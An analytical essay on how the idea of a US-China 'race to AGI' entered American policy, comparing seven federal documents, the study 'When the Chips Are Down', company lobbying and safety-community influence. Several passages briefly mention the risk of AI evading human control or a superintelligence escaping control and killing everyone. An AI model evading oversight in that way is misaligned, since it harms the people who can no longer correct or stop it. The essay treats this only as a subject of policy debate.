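Safety researchers supplied most of the ideas behind a race to AGI, especially that whoever builds it first might dominate everyone else. But most official documents that describe a race don't use those ideas. Companies and China specialists had their own reasons to talk about racing, and by 2025 some of the most outspoken people in the White House thought AGI was hype.

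### Seven documents

The table applies the five claims to the public texts of the main documents.

| | US leadership | Race with China | AGI is the object, and near | Decisive advantage | Loss of control or catastrophe | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Yes | No | No | No | Weapons, hacking, evading human control | Danger without a race |
| National Security Memorandum (2024) | Yes | Rivalry with unnamed competitors | No, but AI is becoming more general | No | Weapons, hacking, "unintended behavior" | Rivalry plus safety tests |
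| US-China commission's recommendation (2024) | Yes | Yes | The object, with no date | Not stated | No | AGI race without the danger |
| AI Action Plan (2025) | Yes | Yes | No | Benefits go to the largest "ecosystem" | Weapons, hacking, "unforeseen risks" | Race for markets |
| Genesis order (2025) | Yes | A race for "technology dominance" | No | No | No | Race to speed up science |
| Executive Order 14409 (2026) | Yes | No, only unnamed adversaries | No | No | Hacking | Danger from misuse |
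| Renaming order (2026) | Yes | No | In name only | No | No | A label |

All seven documents make the first claim. Three describe a race, one of them names AGI as the goal, and none says that whoever reaches it first gains a decisive advantage. Four warn of serious harm, but only Biden's two documents mention AI escaping human control, and neither describes a race. If safety advocates had persuaded officials of their whole argument, the last three claims would tend to appear together. But the one document that sets AGI as a goal doesn't mention the danger of losing control of it.

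Official texts probably understate what people believed. Many offices have to approve a presidential order, which tends to remove anything speculative, and the boldest statements about superintelligence came from individuals such as Representative Ritchie Torres. A blank cell is therefore weak evidence of what any one official believed, but the same gap in seven documents over three years is harder to dismiss.

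### "When the Chips Are Down"

In April 2026 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim published *When the Chips Are Down*, a study of how technology companies and investors became power brokers in the US-China "AI race". One of the four wrote Transformer's history of the idea, which is largely based on the study. The study traces the history of the race story through advertisements, white papers, testimony and submissions to the government, and compares what people said with their contracts, donations and careers.

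The paper identifies three periods. In the first, which began in 2017, technology companies used China to resist regulation, and defense companies used it to sell AI to the military. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI. His company won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

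Under Biden, Eric Schmidt's organizations, the think tanks CSET and RAND, their funder Open Philanthropy, and Anthropic seem to have had more influence. The safety community's influence came through this group, as did the ideas that AGI was imminent and would give whoever built it first a decisive advantage. Under Trump, investors and companies close to the White House used the same race framing to argue for deregulation and exports.

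This kind of evidence can show that people who made an argument also stood to gain from it, but not what officials would have done if nobody had made it. A contractor that warns about China and then wins a contract may have won it because the Pentagon wanted its product. The study's most useful finding is that the race framing persisted when the policies it was supposed to justify changed. Biden's officials cited competition with China when they restricted chip sales, and Trump's officials cited it when they allowed some of those sales again.

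Four overlapping explanations are possible. Safety advocates may have taught officials that AGI would be decisive. Companies may have cited competition with China to win money and avoid rules. Officials may have extended their existing China policy to AI. Or the technology's progress alone may have persuaded them.

### Did safety advocates teach officials that AGI was decisive?

Paul Triolo, a critic of the chip controls, argues in The Cairo Review that much of the policy began in AI alignment circles. Researchers there popularized "compute governance", the idea that governments could steer AI by restricting the hardware it needs. Triolo traces the idea to early papers by Nick Bostrom and to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin, Jack Clark and others. At first, the worry was that anyone might misuse advanced AI. Triolo says it narrowed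 in 2021 and 2022 to the worry that China might misuse AI or reach AGI first. He argues that this worry combined with a separate enthusiasm in Washington for "choke point technologies" to produce the October 2022 controls.

If this is right, some policies should make much more sense to someone who expects a decisive threshold, and people with links to the safety community should have worked on them. The chip controls partly fit this description. Ben Buchanan later said that he and a few colleagues had brought their belief in computing power to the White House, though he denied that the controls depended on AGI. The diffusion rule of January 2025 fits better, because it capped chip sales even to friendly countries.

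In the public record, AGI language was not strongest in Biden's White House, although the explanation also predicts that it would be, because advocates had the best access there. The call for a race to AGI came instead from the US-China commission, five months after Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, and then from Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project. Both wanted national programs to build AGI, which few safety advocates supported.

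Triolo also concedes that Bostrom discussed decisive advantage in connection with open and closed development, not competition between great powers. Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei, who both came from the safety community, applied the idea to competition with China in 2024, but by then defense officials and companies had been talking about an AI race with China for years.

### What companies gained from the race

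OpenAI took the AGI version of the argument to the government unusually early. A *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported Sam Altman's 2017 claim about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project." According to Landymore, in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched "Insane" Plan*, Altman repeatedly made the claim to American intelligence officials, and when they asked for his source he replied, "I've heard things." Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, reports that the agencies found no evidence of such a program. Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026), in *Lawfare Daily*, discuss how Altman sells OpenAI's systems to regulators and world leaders as well as investors.

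In the same year, OpenAI's leaders discussed what staff called the "countries plan". Page Hedley, an adviser on policy and ethics, had suggested ways to avoid an arms race, including an international body for cooperation on safety. Greg Brockman reportedly proposed instead getting world powers such as China and Russia to bid against one another for OpenAI's technology. Landymore quotes Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, describing this as a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation has to fund the company because refusing would be "kind of dangerous". OpenAI dropped the plan after some employees threatened to quit. The company calls this account "ridiculous", according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*.

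If the reports are accurate, in 2017 people at OpenAI already saw the race argument as a way to raise money, six years before ChatGPT made it popular in Washington. The argument relied on the safety community's ideas, because a government would pay billions to keep up only if AGI were both possible and extremely important. But the officials checked the claim about China and AGI and were not convinced.

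Companies used the argument more against regulation, where it may also have worked better. California's SB 1047 would have been the first American law to require safety testing of powerful models before release. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which urged Californians to contact their legislators and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. He mainly objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them, so the veto isn't good evidence that the China argument persuaded him.

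OpenAI opposed the bill too. The AI Now Institute points out that Altman told Congress regulation was "essential" and 15 months later was lobbying against a safety provision. His support for regulation may have been limited from the start. In May 2023, the same month he asked the Senate for a licensing agency, he said OpenAI might leave the European Union if the EU's rules were too strict, according to a Reuters report cited by Abiri. OpenAI's March 2025 submission on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, by Transformer's count.

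Companies and their executives then put money into elections. In August 2025 Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It raised more than $100 million to back candidates who favored the industry's agenda and to fight policies that, in its words, would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta started two super PACs, one focused on AI policy in California and the other on state candidates elsewhere.

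Companies largely define the race in ways that suit their business, as we would expect if they were using China for their own ends. Nvidia sells chips, and says that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Anthropic doesn't sell chips, competes with Chinese models, and wants tighter export controls. But Anthropic also had safety reasons for its position, so it is hard to separate its interests from its beliefs.

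Industry influence is weakest as an explanation for the 2022 controls. Triolo lists more than half a dozen large companies that the controls damaged, including Nvidia, Intel and the chip equipment maker ASML, and puts the cost of the disruption at hundreds of billions of dollars. Industry would have written a different policy. Companies also failed to get Congress to override state AI laws in 2025, even though they and their allies had made the China argument for months.

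*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025), a theoretical paper, treats advocates and companies as parts of one project. It argues that venture capitalists promote AGI together with longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future. Because AGI is vague and always some way off, the paper argues, nobody can disprove the promise, and investors can present risky bets as a duty to humanity. This describes some of the money behind AI companies fairly well. Anthropic's early funders included Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, both prominent in effective altruism. But the paper also describes longtermists as opponents of democratic regulation, which doesn't fit a movement whose members supported SB 1047 while Andreessen Horowitz fought it.

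### Did China policy simply absorb AI?

American officials began to treat China as a strategic competitor before most of them had thought about AGI. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, places talk about AI within a wider revival of Cold War comparisons. In April 2019 Trump called 5G, the mobile phone standard, a race that America must win, although nobody expected 5G to lead to superintelligence.

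If China policy absorbed AI, race language should appear early, in both parties, and among people with no view on AGI, and it did. In 2019, the AI Now Institute noted that talk of an "AI arms race" was gaining ground, and found that its loudest proponents came mostly from the technology industry and the defense establishment. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, told the chamber that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". Liu and Widder point out in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (2026) that Americans also took the first Soviet satellite as proof that they were falling behind.

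The habit of turning a Chinese technology into a race already existed, and would very likely have reached AI without any safety advocates. But it doesn't explain why officials concentrated on the chips used to train large models, or why a commission wanted AGI in particular. It also doesn't easily explain why race language grew in 2025 while the policy of keeping technology from China weakened. Phenomenal World describes how a consensus that security came before selling key technology to rivals broke down, partly because American technology executives wanted foreign markets. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* accuses the administration of "auctioning access to the highest bidder".

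The officials who approved those sales still called AI a "race", which suggests that by then the word was quite useful in domestic politics, especially in arguments against regulation.

### Would progress have been enough?

Officials could tell that AI was improving without hearing it from philosophers. GPT-3 helped convince Buchanan in 2020, ChatGPT drew senators' attention to AI in 2023, and Claude Mythos Preview brought bank chiefs to an urgent meeting in 2026. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many experts now expect this within a decade. An official who asked ordinary AI researchers would have heard steadily shorter forecasts.

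Even here the safety community had some influence. Katja Grace, who led the survey, had also led the online reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. People worried about AI risk helped fund OpenAI and founded Anthropic, whose models were among those that impressed officials in Washington. Without them, progress might have come later or from other companies, so it wasn't entirely independent of the safety community.

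Progress in AI explains why governments paid attention to it much better than it explains why the United States described it as a race. Britain saw the same models and responded in 2023 by inviting companies and governments to Bletchley Park to discuss safety. Triolo credits that process with building a network of national institutes to test models. China's leaders saw them too, and mostly tried to get businesses to use AI. If capability alone led governments to declare a race to AGI, Britain and China should have declared one as well. Mythos also fits this explanation poorly, because it frightened the Trump administration more than any earlier model but led to an order with less race language than the Action Plan.

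Progress in AI probably contributed to the race framing mainly by making the arguments for it believable. Altman told officials about a Chinese AGI project in 2017 but failed to persuade them. In 2024, when chatbots were widely available, all 12 members of the commission agreed to call for an American AGI project.

### 2025

Race language became most prominent under officials who rejected safety arguments, which is hard to explain if safety advocates were its main source. DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. David Sacks said the model showed that Trump was right to revoke the order, because it had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". He and Sriram Krishnan later dismissed the idea that AGI was imminent.

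Officials may have privately believed in AGI. The Japan Times (2025), citing three people familiar with the call, reports that Altman spoke to Trump by phone for 25 minutes days before the inauguration and said that the industry would achieve AGI during his term. They also used the call to prepare the announcement of Stargate. Trump embraced the data centers, but AGI didn't appear in his orders or in the Action Plan. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners who had recommended a national AGI project, became an under secretary of state, but the administration still didn't start one and instead approved the sale of H200 chips to China.

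Company influence and existing China policy explain this period better than AI safety arguments do. Transformer notes that Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, Michael Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI, and JD Vance had worked for one of Peter Thiel's investment firms. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, as did Altman personally. The donations don't show that anyone bought a policy. But the officials' careers are a more obvious source than Bostrom for the idea that a company or country wins by getting the most customers.

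Safety advocates may also have encouraged the race framing less directly, by giving opponents proposals to argue against. Andreessen published his essay on the danger of Chinese dominance a week after the extinction statement, the campaign over SB 1047 answered a bill that safety groups supported, and Sacks used R1 to attack a safety order. Each time, opponents cited China in response to a proposed or existing rule. Blaming advocates for this would be unfair, since Mark Zuckerberg had given the same response in 2018 to senators worried about privacy. Still, the more seriously Congress took the risk of catastrophe, the more opponents of regulation needed an argument that sounded equally serious, and losing to China was the best one available.

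### Borrowed concepts and borrowed conclusions

Amadori and colleagues divide experts into three camps, which helps show which of the safety community's ideas officials adopted and which they left out. The "dominance" camp expects the first country or company to build superintelligence to overwhelm everyone else. The "extinction" camp expects superintelligence to escape control and perhaps kill everyone. The "replacement" camp expects AI to take over much human work without overturning the balance of power.

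The first two camps largely agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but disagree about whether the builders of a superintelligence could control it. Someone who thinks they could has a reason to race, while someone who doesn't has a reason to stop everybody, including their own country. An official could therefore learn almost the whole theory from safety advocates and still favor racing because they disagreed about control.

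The US-China commission and the Special Competitive Studies Project did roughly this. Sacks and Krishnan are closest to the replacement camp, and they added a race for customers, so they had little need for the theory.

Officials adopted some of the safety community's conclusions. Biden's 2023 order, the 2024 memorandum, the Action Plan and the June 2026 order all include testing models for dangerous abilities. This testing is probably the community's clearest success in federal policy, and it doesn't depend on the idea of a race. Chip controls are a mixed case, because many safety advocates supported them but officials also had military reasons for them.

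### What advocates say about their part

It would be wrong to attribute Washington's race framing to the AI safety community as a whole, because some safety researchers had opposed it from the beginning. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) cited Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2018 warning in arguing that even the story of a race makes precautions and cooperation less likely, though it also described a race as already under way in practice. Grace published "AI is not an arms race" in *Time* the day after the 2023 extinction statement. In 2024 Western and Chinese scientists met in Beijing and proposed shared red lines, including one against systems that substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction.

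Others thought AI safety arguments had contributed to the race framing. The member of the effective altruists' forum who wrote "we contributed to this" after the commission's report blamed the influence of *Situational Awareness*. Triolo wrote in 2025 that effective altruists and supporters of compute governance should reconsider their policies and narratives, and that "this review has yet to happen". *When the Chips Are Down* is at least a start on that review, since Ó hÉigeartaigh has worked on AI risk for years and Hashim edits Transformer, which Open Philanthropy's successor funds. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote of the race story that "the world should not be lost on the basis of a fiction".

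Amodei and Clark have defended the other side of the argument. After DeepSeek's success, Amodei wrote that democracies needed better models than China's to prevail, and that a temporary lead could become durable. Clark said in May 2025 that DeepSeek was overhyped, but might become a closer competitor with as much computing power as it wanted. On this view, the chip controls were working and safety advocates had been right to support them. It was better for a careful country to lead than a careless one, and officials couldn't have prepared for powerful AI without being told how powerful it might become.

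The defense is reasonable if the lead goes to countries and companies that use it to be careful. But in 2017 Amodei warned that an AI race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". Triolo thinks the same risks had become more pressing by 2025, when Amodei was arguing for winning the race. He may have sincerely changed his mind after deciding that the race would happen with or without him. But he also had a commercial interest in the outcome. In an early pitch to investors, which Amadori and colleagues quote from TechCrunch, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up".
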